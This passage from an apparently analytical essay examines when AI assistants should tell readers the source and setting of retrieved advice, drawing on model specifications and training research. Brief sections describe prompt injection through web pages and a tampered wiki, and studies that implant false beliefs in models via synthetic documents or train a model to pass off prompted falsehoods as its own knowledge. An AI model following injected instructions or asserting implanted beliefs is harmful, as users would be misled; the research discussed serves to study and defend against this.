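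The argument for telling readers the setting applies even when the answer is right. A beekeeper who reads that British and New Zealand practice differ in September learns what to feed the bees, and also to check which country the advice comes from next time. This benefit is smaller for someone who needs one fact quickly, and a list of sources alone won't provide much of it because readers open so few links.

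### What the assistant can see

The beekeeping post might have a British web address, and the replies might mention British weather. An assistant that receives these clues and the user's location can detect the mismatch. If the retrieval system removes the clues, the assistant can still recognize that feeding advice depends on the season and tell the user that the post's country is unknown.

One objection is that an assistant with so much information should use it to vet the advice, then take responsibility for the result. A good pharmacist doesn't name a source for every sentence. If an assistant keeps saying "according to a forum", the company behind it can take credit when the answer works and blame the forum when it doesn't. The company would be claiming to be only what Goffman calls the animator, the party that voices someone else's words, although its system chose the source and often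 wrote the words.

The objection succeeds for advice that the assistant can check. The assistant should check it and then state it plainly. The objection is much weaker for advice that no available evidence can settle, such as patients' reports of a side effect that nobody has studied. "Some patients report this" is the most accurate description of that evidence, and leaving out the patients would overstate what anyone knows.

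Attribution also doesn't cancel responsibility. A newspaper that prints a quack's recommended dose is still responsible for printing it, even if it names the quack accurately. Likewise, an assistant that finds dangerous advice on a forum should warn against it or leave it out, rather than just adding "users say".

Another objection is that an assistant that discounts whole classes of source could repeat the error of testimonial injustice across millions of conversations. Miranda Fricker uses this term in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) for cases where hearers give a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. Her main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whom a white jury disbelieves despite strong evidence of his innocence.

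Giving forum posts little weight isn't prejudice in Fricker's sense, because it applies to every poster alike. However, it can do the most harm to groups whose experience institutions have rarely recorded, such as people with a rare illness, because a forum may be the only place where they have written it down. The objection is strongest against filtering, which removes their testimony without anyone noticing, whereas signalling the setting lets the testimony into the answer.

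The wording still matters, because a label can bring out the reader's prejudice. "A Reddit user claims" and "three people who say they have this implant report" might describe the same posts. From the longer phrase, the reader can see why these people could know something that a doctor without the implant might not. It includes "who say they have" because the assistant can't confirm that they have the implant.

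### What it costs to tell the reader

Readers soon stop noticing warnings that appear everywhere, and many find them irritating. OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* in March 2026 that an update to one of its ChatGPT models "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", in response to user feedback. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, also treats needless hedging as a fault. In one example from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a user asks for a short code that many programming tutorials print. OpenAI rates the correct code alone as compliant, but rates the same code after "If I remember correctly" as having "minor issues".

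This is a good argument against general caveats. It is much weaker against a condition specific to the advice, such as "in autumn", which takes two words and tells the beekeeper when to follow it. Readers also have more reason to pay attention to the setting if the assistant mentions it only when it matters.

Labels can also reassure people too much. "According to a hospital guideline" might persuade a patient at home to take a dose that is safe only on a ward. A more impressive source name would make this problem worse, but "a hospital guideline for patients on a monitor" is safer because it includes the limit on the advice. Once readers expect labels, they may also assume that an unlabelled joke is serious. That problem has no complete solution, but a company can at least avoid promising that its assistant will label every joke.

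Naming a forum may harm the people who write there. For example, people who have left a strict religious community might use a small forum to discuss how to talk to relatives who still belong to it. If an assistant names the forum and quotes a post word for word, anyone can search for the post, including those relatives. The members wrote for one another, so the answer would cause the kind of context collapse that the Twitter users in Marwick and boyd's study feared.

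The assistant can usually describe the setting without identifying the group. For example, it can write "People who have left similar communities suggest meeting somewhere neutral" so that the reader knows whose experience the advice reflects. It should leave out usernames and exact wording, and probably the link as well. This makes the advice harder to verify, which is a small loss for a suggestion about where to meet but a greater one for advice about medicines, where the assistant should rely on a source it can name. There is little to protect on a large public forum about dishwashers, and a member who worked out a difficult repair might like the credit.

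In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to give out a person's private details when a user asks for them, even if those details are already on the web. This rule doesn't clearly cover an answer that exposes a forum member while helping somebody else.

### Four policies

Even when all four premises hold, naming the source is only one way to deal with unsuitable advice. The table compares four policies for the question about bees.

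| Policy | What the New Zealand beekeeper gets | Works best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter silently | An answer based only on official and bee-club pages | Good sources cover the question | Loses knowledge that exists only on forums |
| Check and restate | "If the hive needs food, use thin syrup, because September is spring in New Zealand." | The assistant can check the advice and its conditions | A mistaken check sounds as firm as a correct one |
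| Report with the setting named | "Beekeepers on a British forum use thick syrup in September, which is autumn there." | The advice looks useful but the assistant can't confirm it | The reader has to work out what follows |
| Decline | "I found no feeding advice for your region. A local bee club should know." | A mistake would be serious and the evidence is poor | The reader gets no help, or looks somewhere worse |

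Checking and restating gives the beekeeper the best answer here. It also shows how an assistant can preserve the setting without signalling it. The assistant needs to know that the post is British to correct the season, but it doesn't need to mention the post to the beekeeper. If the beekeeper has already read the post and asks why the advice differs, the assistant should explain that the forum's members were preparing for winter.

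Two examples in the October 2025 Model Spec follow the same pattern. In one, a user gives their income and social security number and asks about a tax credit. A web search finds a page that recommends checking eligibility through a link containing the user's income and social security number. The compliant model keeps looking and directs the user to official tax resources, and the part of its answer that OpenAI prints doesn't mention the page. In the other, a user asks the model to follow security instructions on a company wiki that an attacker has altered. The compliant model tells the user that the page includes an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication and could be compromised. The model can leave out the page in the tax example because the user has never seen it. The wiki user needs the warning because they already trust the wiki and may follow its instructions by hand.

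Developers can also filter sources before the search begins. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a November 2026 release of healthcare versions of OpenAI's models, which can search "a dedicated medical evidence index" and return findings with citations. This should keep satire and fake cures out of the answers. Such an index would probably also leave out patients' posts, so an assistant that relied on it alone might find nothing for someone with a symptom that trials haven't recorded. The index also wouldn't adapt professional advice to a patient at home.

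Declining is safest for the company and often disappointing for the user. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone can't tell a model when to decline, because the model doesn't know in advance whether its hedged answer will be right. That takes numbers. Suppose a hedged right answer is worth 1, no answer 0 and a hedged wrong answer −4. If the answer has a probability q of being right, its expected value is:

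q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−4) = 5q − 4

This is positive only when q is above 0.8, so a model that is 70% sure should decline. If the penalty for a wrong answer is only 1, the threshold falls to 0.5 and the same model should answer. An assistant should therefore decline much more readily when asked about a child's dose of medicine than when asked about syrup for bees.

### When to mention the setting

The decision to mention a setting can also depend on expected costs and benefits. Let p be the chance that the advice doesn't fit the reader's situation. Let r be the share of those readers who would act differently if the answer mentioned the setting, L the harm that each of them would avoid, and c the cost of the caveat to each person who reads it. The assistant should signal when:

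p × r × L > c

L and c must be in the same units, and minutes of the reader's time are convenient. Take the forum where owners of one type of coffee machine recommend vinegar for limescale. Suppose there is a 2% chance that vinegar would damage the reader's machine (p = 0.02), and that 30% of the owners at risk would heed a warning to check the manual (r = 0.3). Each reader spends six seconds reading the warning and being mildly annoyed by it (c = 0.1 minutes), and replacing a damaged seal takes 100 minutes (L = 100).

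The warning saves each reader an expected 0.02 × 0.3 × 100 = 0.6 minutes and takes 0.1 minutes to read, so the assistant should include it. Out of 1,000 readers, 20 own a machine that vinegar would damage, and six of them heed the warning. Those six save a total of 600 minutes, while all 1,000 readers together spend 100 minutes reading it.

Now suppose the same forum recommends a grind setting, and the only harm to someone with a different machine is a bad cup of coffee and five minutes making another. With the other numbers unchanged, the benefit is 0.02 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.03 minutes, which is less than 0.1, so the assistant should just give the tip. The break-even point is L = 0.1 / (0.02 × 0.3), or about 17 minutes.

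The rule compares including a caveat only with saying nothing, but the assistant may have a better option: checking the source, which can remove the need to mention it. If the assistant can look up the user's coffee machine and rule out nine-tenths of the possible mismatches, p falls to 0.002 and the benefit to 0.06 minutes, so the warning about vinegar is no longer worth including.

The wording affects r. "According to a forum" might lead very few owners to act differently, because it leaves out what could go wrong. "Vinegar can damage the seals on some machines" gives them something to check without naming the source. The rule therefore often favours stating a condition over naming a forum.

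The rule also ignores readers who are put off good advice. Let f be the share of people with suitable machines who abandon the vinegar because of the caveat, and G the benefit they lose. The condition becomes:

p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G

If G is 20 minutes and 1% of these people give up, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.01 × 20, or about 0.3, and the caveat is still worthwhile. If 5% give up, the right-hand side is about 1.1 and the caveat does more harm than good. Even a slightly off-putting label can matter, because when p is small the advice suits nearly all readers.

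The rule also calls for too many warnings when the possible harm is very serious. If L is ten million minutes, or about 19 years of life, then with r = 0.3 and c = 0.1 the rule calls for a warning whenever p exceeds about one in 30 million. Almost every answer about food, medicine or electricity would then carry a warning, and readers would stop noticing them. To prevent this, c has to include how much each warning weakens later ones, which is hard to measure.

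Some reasons for naming a source don't appear in the formula. A reader may want to know who is giving the advice, and a hobbyist who spent years working something out may deserve credit even if nobody would act differently. The formula also adds up time saved and lost across everyone, so a policy can pass even if it puts most of the risk on a few people, such as those who don't read the language well. Nobody knows p or r precisely, so the formula is more useful for seeing which number matters in a given case than for producing a verdict.

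### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI released the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that the company has reorganised its guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that honesty and transparency include being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both values support telling readers about a setting that would affect their choice. A third value, care, includes doing work that people can rely on, which supports checking the advice first.

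In the new text, OpenAI also asks the model to predict how people would react to information they don't have. The model is told to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). This is close to estimating r in the threshold rule. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email, but the same reasoning covers someone about to follow advice meant as a joke. OpenAI adds that the model must not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made.

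Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adapt to what it knows about the user, silently or naturally where possible, without overgeneralising or revealing private information. That amounts to preserving the user's setting without signalling it. For example, an assistant that remembers that a user lives in New Zealand could correct the season without mentioning the memory.

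In the October 2025 version, OpenAI asked the model to express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", with more emphasis when the model is less sure or a mistake would do more harm. These factors correspond roughly to r, p and L. The guidance reflects the cost of the caveat, c, only indirectly, by ranking confident right answers above hedged ones.

Two of OpenAI's examples involve the source as well as the model's confidence. When asked for Paraguay's population, the compliant model gives a current estimate and attributes it to the website Worldometer's elaboration of United Nations data. OpenAI counts an answer that cites Paraguay's 2022 census as a violation because the figure is probably out of date. The census is the more official source, so OpenAI was judging the answer by whether it suits the question rather than by its source's prestige.

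In the other example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The compliant answer tells the user what kind of evidence exists by mentioning "reports suggesting" an interest and adding that neither company has confirmed it. Stating the motive as fact and replying vaguely that it's all speculation are both violations, and neither gives the user that information.

For factual questions, OpenAI asked for evidence-based information from reliable sources. It set a stricter rule for retrieved pages, to stop attacks in which a web page contains hidden commands for the model. By default, text from tools and websites has no authority, so the model should treat any instructions in it as information. OpenAI added that "a random web page should not be trusted at all". But a model could follow this rule perfectly and still pass on the advice to "add 1/8 cup of glue", because that instruction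 is for the cook, not the model.

OpenAI also prohibited lies of omission, which it defined as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. This would apply to a model that recognised a column as satire and still presented its claims as fact, but not to a model that failed to recognise the satire.

OpenAI has revised the text several times since then. In August 2026, according to its release notes, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant when a user repeats something from a satirical article. Mowshowitz considers the October 2026 version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. He also complains that several principles already determine the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples teach the model little about difficult cases. Forum advice that is probably right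 but can't be confirmed is one such difficult case.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) generally favours "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually" over clear rules. It asks Anthropic's model, Claude, to be open about how confident it is and to share relevant information by default. Like OpenAI's models, Claude should treat instructions in search results and documents as information. But Anthropic also asks Claude to judge how far to trust the content, and to be sceptical of unreliable websites. This comes closer to addressing the problem of misplaced advice, though a model that distrusts only unreliable websites could still pass on a sound hospital protocol to the wrong reader.

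More specific rules may exist in supplementary guidelines, which Anthropic says it might give Claude on subjects such as medical advice and tool integrations, often because they contain "detailed knowledge or context that Claude doesn't have by default". A guideline on medical advice would be a natural place to explain when Claude should tell a patient that a source was written for nurses.

Published guidelines describe how a company wants its models to behave, but the models don't always comply. As Cornelißen notes, OpenAI acknowledges in its current Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. *SpecEval* (2025) proposes as a minimum standard that a model should satisfy its developer's specification, as judged by that developer's own models. When OpenAI measured compliance in March 2026, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those tests covered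 only text and left out agentic settings, in which a model uses tools over several steps, so they provide little evidence of how the models treat advice found by searching.

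## Training models to track sources and word advice accordingly

Guidelines such as OpenAI's Model Spec affect a model's answers only if its developer trains it to follow them. Developers can teach a model about sources during pretraining, when it learns to predict text, or during post-training, when it learns to behave as an assistant.

Pretraining documents usually arrive without source labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of web pages about Apple's Tim Cook, which range from biographies to memes such as "Tim doesn't cook anymore". A person who opens one of these pages can see what kind it is, but the model gets only the text. Developers often have the web addresses, because most of the text comes from an open archive that records them.

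### Learning which sources to trust

A model can learn from experience to trust one source more than another. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues first reported this in 2023 and call it implicit meta-learning, because early training changes how the model learns later without anyone designing it to (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, 2024).

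They used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and facts about 4,000 famous people, most of whom they renamed with meaningless aliases. In the first stage, some training documents defined an alias, for example by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra, and others contained questions and answers about the aliases. Every definition began with one of two random strings, or tags, each representing a source. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, so the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched, so one might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers about "abc" described somebody else.

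In the second stage, the model was trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers to check them against. It later answered questions about these aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, and only the tags could explain it.

The likely reason is that absorbing reliable definitions in the first stage helps the model predict answers in other documents, while absorbing unreliable ones doesn't. After this training, a new definition with the reliable tag therefore changes the model's later answers more than one with the unreliable tag does. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the tags come to mean something like "the following statement is true" and "the following statement is false". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains the result as the model inferring how reliable each source is from facts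 scattered across the training data.

The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. But when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, though the model did better with the reliable tag when they merged the two stages. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount definitions with the unreliable tag.

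If every article from The Onion carried the newspaper's name, a model might learn in the same way to absorb less from it. This could help even in a data void. Few other pages cover how many rocks to eat, but many contradict The Onion's other stories, and the second stage of the experiment shows that a model can extend its distrust of a source to claims it can't check.

### Adding web addresses to the training text

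Metadata conditioning means training a model on documents with source information attached. Gao and colleagues' version, MeCo, has three steps:

1. For the first 90% of training, put the site's address above each document, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org".
2. Score the model only on how well it predicts the document, not the address.
3. For the last 10%, train on documents without addresses, so that the model also works when it has none.

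A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests after MeCo training on 160 billion tokens. With ordinary training, it averaged 55.7% on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo matched that average with a third less data.

Users could also steer the model with the addresses. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site above the question and 53.6% with the address of the forum 4chan. Invented addresses worked too, such as factquizmaster.com for questions about general facts. So the model had learned to connect an address with a kind of writing. But Gao and colleagues also tried scrambled addresses with no readable words, and concluded that the main role of an address is to group documents from the same source. Grouping could help a model learn that The Onion's articles resemble one another,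 but it doesn't identify them as jokes.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared full web addresses, scores for educational quality, and labels for a page's topic and format, and found that only addresses sped up training. When tested with five worked examples in the prompt, a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the result an ordinary model reached after 100 billion. Adding quality scores to the addresses cancelled the benefit. The training pages had already been selected as educational, so the scores may have done little to distinguish them.

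Without worked examples in the prompt, the addresses made almost no difference. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce MeCo's advantage, possibly because they used different data, models and tests. Topic and format labels were useful for steering the finished model, however. This matters here because a page's format is closer to its setting than a quality score is.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, suggest why prompt length matters. They trained small models on strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars. For some models, half the training strings came with labels identifying the grammar. At test time no model got labels, and each had to continue a string correctly from its first few symbols.

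| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with full labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 83% |

A model that can read the grammar from a label has less need to work it out from the symbols, so it never gets good at recognising a grammar from a short sample and fails when the label is missing. With longer samples, it catches up with the model trained without labels, and models trained with partial labels slightly outperformed that model.

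Retrieval systems often give a model a short passage with its address removed. If the same thing happens with real text, a model that learned to recognise satire from addresses could be worse at spotting it in such a passage than one that never saw addresses. Developers who train with source labels should therefore also supply them when the model answers. Higuchi and colleagues found that models trained with labels predicted text much better when they also had labels at test time.

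Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested this combination on news articles. They put each article's web address, country and continent above the text during training, then asked the model questions whose answers depend on where the reader lives, such as "When does the school year start?" September is the right answer in the United States but not in Australia. Each of the 1,700 questions came in two versions that differed only in the country given. The test measured how often the model's preferred answer changed to suit the country.

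With one billion parameters, the model trained with labels switched correctly in 7.8% of pairs, and the one trained without them in 6.0%. With three billion, the figures were 24.1% and 21.4%. Both models in each comparison received the country with the question, so the difference comes from training alone. The gain is modest and much smaller than the gain from using a larger model. Still, the model learned to use labels describing where an article came from to suit its answer to a reader, which is the same skill an assistant needs to help the beekeeper in New Zealand.

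### Why a label in the training data is not enough

Models can absorb a claim even when the documents supporting it carry an explicit warning. For each false claim they tested in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of invented documents that supported it. The claims ranged from subtle (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air) to egregious (gravity follows an inverse cube law). In one version, every document opened with a warning that someone had put it in the training data to make models "believe something false". A longer warning also pointed out which parts were false.

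The warnings weakened models' belief in egregious claims but made little or no difference to their belief in plausible ones, even though models easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous or invented ones had no effect.

A difference in training can explain why this result seems to conflict with the experiment on tags. Pythia had seen thousands of answers that showed which tag to trust, but nothing in Llama's training showed that documents with a warning were a poor guide to anything else. Llama was scored on predicting the words in each document, and a model that has absorbed the false claim predicts those words better, regardless of the warning above them.

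Slocum and colleagues did find one instruction that worked. They trained the model on conversations that began by telling it that certain claims were false and that it must pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the claims. They think the model learned the claims as part of a role. Placing the same instruction above ordinary documents gave only partial protection. Developers could try presenting satire as a role in the same way, but the experiment did not include satire.

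Correcting text can work better than labelling it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on Facebook posts which said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. The models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Models still learned the false story from posts that corrected the number to 24 but kept the wording about arrests. Correcting The Onion's articles would destroy them, so satire needs another solution.

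A model may treat a doubtful claim more carefully when the claim appears in its prompt instead of its training data. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in a marked field of Qwen3-8B's prompt. When the original model's answer agreed with such a fact, it nearly always attributed the fact to the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger wanted to remove this habit because a model that believes whatever testers tell it would be useful in safety evaluations. They trained the model on documents that each treated a false fact as true and had that fact in the marked field. After training on 10,000 facts, the model presented new false facts as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%. It sometimes invented authorities to support them.

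The original model's behaviour is encouraging for retrieval, since search results also reach the model through its prompt. But the experiment shows how easily training can remove attribution. Sample answers that restate web pages without mentioning them may accidentally teach assistants to leave out their sources.

### Sample answers and paired prompts

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to fit the wording of its advice to the kind of source. Researchers have tested several of the necessary methods separately, and the training data described here is a proposal for combining them.

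Developers could begin with examples for each setting, each containing a question, a retrieved passage, a description of the passage's source and a well-worded answer. But the jokes in such a collection will mostly sound like jokes and the guidelines like guidelines, so a model could learn to judge a passage by its tone and ignore the description of its source.

Paired prompts prevent this. Both prompts contain the same question and passage, and only the source differs, so the model can't get both right from the passage alone. Schuster and colleagues' fine-tuning against repetition relied on a similar contrast. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models barely distinguish reliable news sites from unreliable ones when they revise an answer, and pairs might also help with that.

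Suppose a user asks, "I want to walk out to Skerrow at low tide tomorrow. How long have I got?" Skerrow is an invented tidal island, and in both prompts the search returns the sentence "The causeway stays dry for two hours after low tide."

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The harbour office's safety page for visitors, updated this month | A novel set on Skerrow in the 1890s |
| Target answer | "The causeway stays dry for two hours after low tide, so be back on the mainland before then. The harbour office can confirm tomorrow's tide times." | "The only crossing time I found is in a novel, so I can't tell you how long is safe. Please ask the harbour office before you set out." |
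| What the model should learn | Endorse current advice written for people in the user's position | Don't pass on a detail that only had to work in a story |

The second answer leaves out the two hours, because a reader in a hurry might remember the number but not that it came from a novel. A third version of the prompt could attribute the sentence to someone who walked across last week. The assistant should then report the time as that person's experience and tell the user to confirm it.

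Developers also need pairs in which the source differs but the target answer is the same. "Hold a burn under cool running water for 20 minutes" should get the same firm endorsement whether it comes from a nurse's leaflet or a novel, because the model can check it against first-aid guidance. Without such pairs, the model might learn to hedge all advice it finds in fiction.

Companies often use one model to write training answers for another, which is risky when the answers contain hedges. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, to describe predictions with phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely". The models usually chose the same phrase for a repeated prediction, but across different predictions they often chose a stronger phrase for a lower probability. Giving the models precomputed statistics didn't solve the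 problem. People should therefore check at least a sample of the hedges in the training answers.

### Rewarding answers that help readers decide

A model can learn by imitating sample answers. In reinforcement learning, it instead tries its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed basing the reward on what a reader believes afterwards. It defines a model's wording as calibrated if readers make calibrated forecasts from it, meaning that things they think are 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time.

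Their training has two stages. First, the model writes many answers to the same request, and another model combines them into one text with statements of confidence based on how often each claim appeared. The original model trains on these texts and so learns to express doubt. In the second stage, it writes a new answer, and a stand-in for the human reader uses that answer to make a forecast about a related question. The reward is:

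R = log P(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, z is the text the reader has seen, y is the correct answer, and P is the probability the reader gave to y. The reward is zero if the reader was certain and right, and very negative if the reader was nearly certain and wrong. On average, the reader scores best by giving the true probability.

The Skerrow pair shows how such a reward could teach a model to use sources, although Band and colleagues did not use it for this purpose. Suppose statements like this one are true 95% of the time when they come from a harbour office and 50% when they come from a novel. The table shows the average reward, with natural logarithms, for three ways of wording the answers.

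| Wording | Harbour office | Novel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always firm: the reader is 95% sure both times | −0.20 | −1.52 | −0.86 |
| Same caveat every time: the reader is 70% sure both times | −0.40 | −0.78 | −0.59 |
| Matched to the source: the reader is 95% sure, then 50% | −0.20 | −0.69 | −0.45 |

A firm answer based on the novel scores an average of 0.5 × log 0.95 + 0.5 × log 0.05 = −1.52. Wording that matches the source gets the best average score, without anyone having to write a rule about novels.

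In their own tests, Band and colleagues found that their trained version of Llama 2 7B was significantly better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to writing biographies.

The reward needs questions with known answers, so developers can't use it to teach a model how to word patients' reports of a side effect that nobody has studied. It also ignores the stakes, penalizing a wrong forecast about a tide as much as one about a film director, because Band and colleagues expect readers with good forecasts to weigh the consequences themselves. A visitor who doesn't know how fast a tide can come in may not do that. Developers could increase the penalty according to the harm a bad decision would cause, though they would have to estimate that harm.

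Later methods match the wording to the model's own confidence instead of a reader's forecast. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question and measured what share of the other answers were compatible with each one. They used that share to choose a hedge from a table, such as "likely" for 55–70% and "certain" for more than 90%, and trained the model on the hedged answers. On a scale where 1 means the wording matches confidence perfectly and 0.5 means it ignores confidence, training raised one model's score from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the model to express uncertainty, without training, raised it to 0.58. Hedges included in the sentence worked better than hedges added afterwards.

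This method would not have prevented the answer about rocks. If a search returns only ResFrac's copy of the article, all ten answers may recommend one small rock a day, and because they agree, the table would label the advice "certain". In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict whether they would answer correctly, and concluded that such training may not teach models to detect the errors they make confidently.

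Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, instead split the task between two models. The first learns to attach a numerical confidence score to each sentence, and the second turns the scores into hedges that suit the text and its audience. Liu and colleagues criticise fixed templates for producing repetitive sentences. Human judges preferred the resulting hedges to those of the strongest rival method 96% of the time on average. The scores still measure only the first model's consistency. But because the rewriting is a separate step, developers could also give the second model a description of the source and change its instructions without repeating the expensive training, though this extension is untested.

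### How the training could go wrong

A model could learn to add the same caveat to everything, and almost certainly will if graders give credit whenever an answer mentions its source. Even the reward based on readers' forecasts could encourage this in a model that hasn't yet learned to tell sources apart, because a constant caveat scores better than constant firmness (−0.59 against −0.86). Sutradhar and Roger dealt with a similar problem by mixing in ordinary requests where the marked field was empty or irrelevant, and rewarding the model for answering as it had before. Developers could likewise include many questions for which the best answer doesn't mention a source.

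A model could also memorise the names of sites without learning to recognise what their authors intended. Names carry some information. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that a model's internal credibility scores for eight news brands closely followed a professional rating, with a correlation of 0.88, though eight brands are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Names are less useful for obscure sites, and they mislead when text is copied to another site. A model that has learned that The Onion publishes satire can still trust ResFrac's copy of an Onion article.

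Learned trust may also become outdated. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) trained small networks on prediction problems that came with a description of the likely answer. The networks relied on each description about as much as its reliability during training justified, even when that reliability changed in testing, because nothing in the description revealed the change. Similarly, a language model might keep trusting a health site after a supplement company has bought it.

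Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest training with source information to improve models' judgement of sources, but warn against simply fitting a model to the sources in their benchmark. Developers can reduce this risk by inventing site names, moving them between examples and reserving some kinds of site for testing. They can also vary a page's purpose without changing the site's name, for instance by putting an April Fools' notice on a hospital's website.

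The examples should also vary the subject, because a source can be good on one subject and poor on another. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes this as a core limitation of giving each source a single rating. For example, the model should trust a forum for dishwasher owners more than a hospital on a question about a hose clip.

Graders who prefer confident answers could undo this training. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. If graders see only the two answers about Skerrow, they may well prefer the one that gives a time. Showing them the source would let them see why the other answer is better when the time comes from a novel. Developers could also ask graders what they would do after reading each answer, rather than which one they prefer.

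Finally, a model can learn to word advice correctly without changing how it uses its sources. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that their rewards may have taught the model to stop naming the prompt without affecting how much it believed the facts. A model could also learn to add "this comes from a novel" while still relying on the novel.

Tian and Rizoiu found this kind of gap between answers and decisions. They trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, then used each model's yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time, but the false capital's share of the picks rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Some picks were wrong even for facts the model got right when asked directly. Further training on the truth restored the direct answers but not the decisions.

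An assistant that plans trips should therefore have to plan trips during training. If it warns that the crossing time comes from a novel but still relies on it to schedule the walk back from Skerrow for 90 minutes after low tide, it should get no reward for the warning.

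## Testing whether the wording fits the source

To find out whether such training works, developers need to measure how strongly an answer endorses the advice and what readers then do with it, as well as whether the answer names the source. Researchers have built many parts of such a test for other purposes, but no published test appears to combine them for advice.

| Part of the test | What researchers have done | What remains a proposal |
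|---|---|---|
| Source swap | Measured how a stated source changes which answer a model picks | Measuring how it changes the wording of advice |
| Calibration | Compared hedges with accuracy on factual questions | Doing this for each kind of source |
| Missed and needless signals | Suggested counting justified and unjustified changes separately | Counting them for settings such as satire |
| Grading | Written checklists about lost hedges and conditions | Adding questions about jokes, fiction and intended readers |
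| Reader outcomes | Tested links and phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" | Testing phrases about the source |
| Live audits | Checked sourcing and accuracy in AI products | Repeating each question and sorting the results by kind of source |

### Changing only the source

A source-swap test changes only a claim's stated source and measures how the answer changes. Suppose a user asks what to wear to Corrin Falls, an invented waterfall, and the search returns "The path is fine in ordinary shoes." One prompt attributes the sentence to the park authority's visitor guide, and the other to a forum for hill runners. Raters read each answer and estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely the answer makes it seem that ordinary shoes are enough. The average of these estimates is the answer's endorsement.

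Suppose the model's endorsement is 0.80 with the guide and 0.75 with the forum, a shift of 0.05. Suppose also that claims like this one are sound for ordinary visitors 90% of the time when they come from such guides, but only 50% of the time when they come from hill runners, who are used to rough ground. The shift should then be near 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, so the model has made only an eighth of the change it should have made. Its endorsement was about 0.10 too low for the guide and 0.25 too high for the forum.

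The target of 0.40 applies only if the assistant can't check the claim. If the search also finds a recent survey of the path, both answers should follow the survey and the shift should be close to zero. A good test includes both claims the assistant can check and claims it can't. Most of the 299 US users in a study by Ashkinaze and colleagues agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one.

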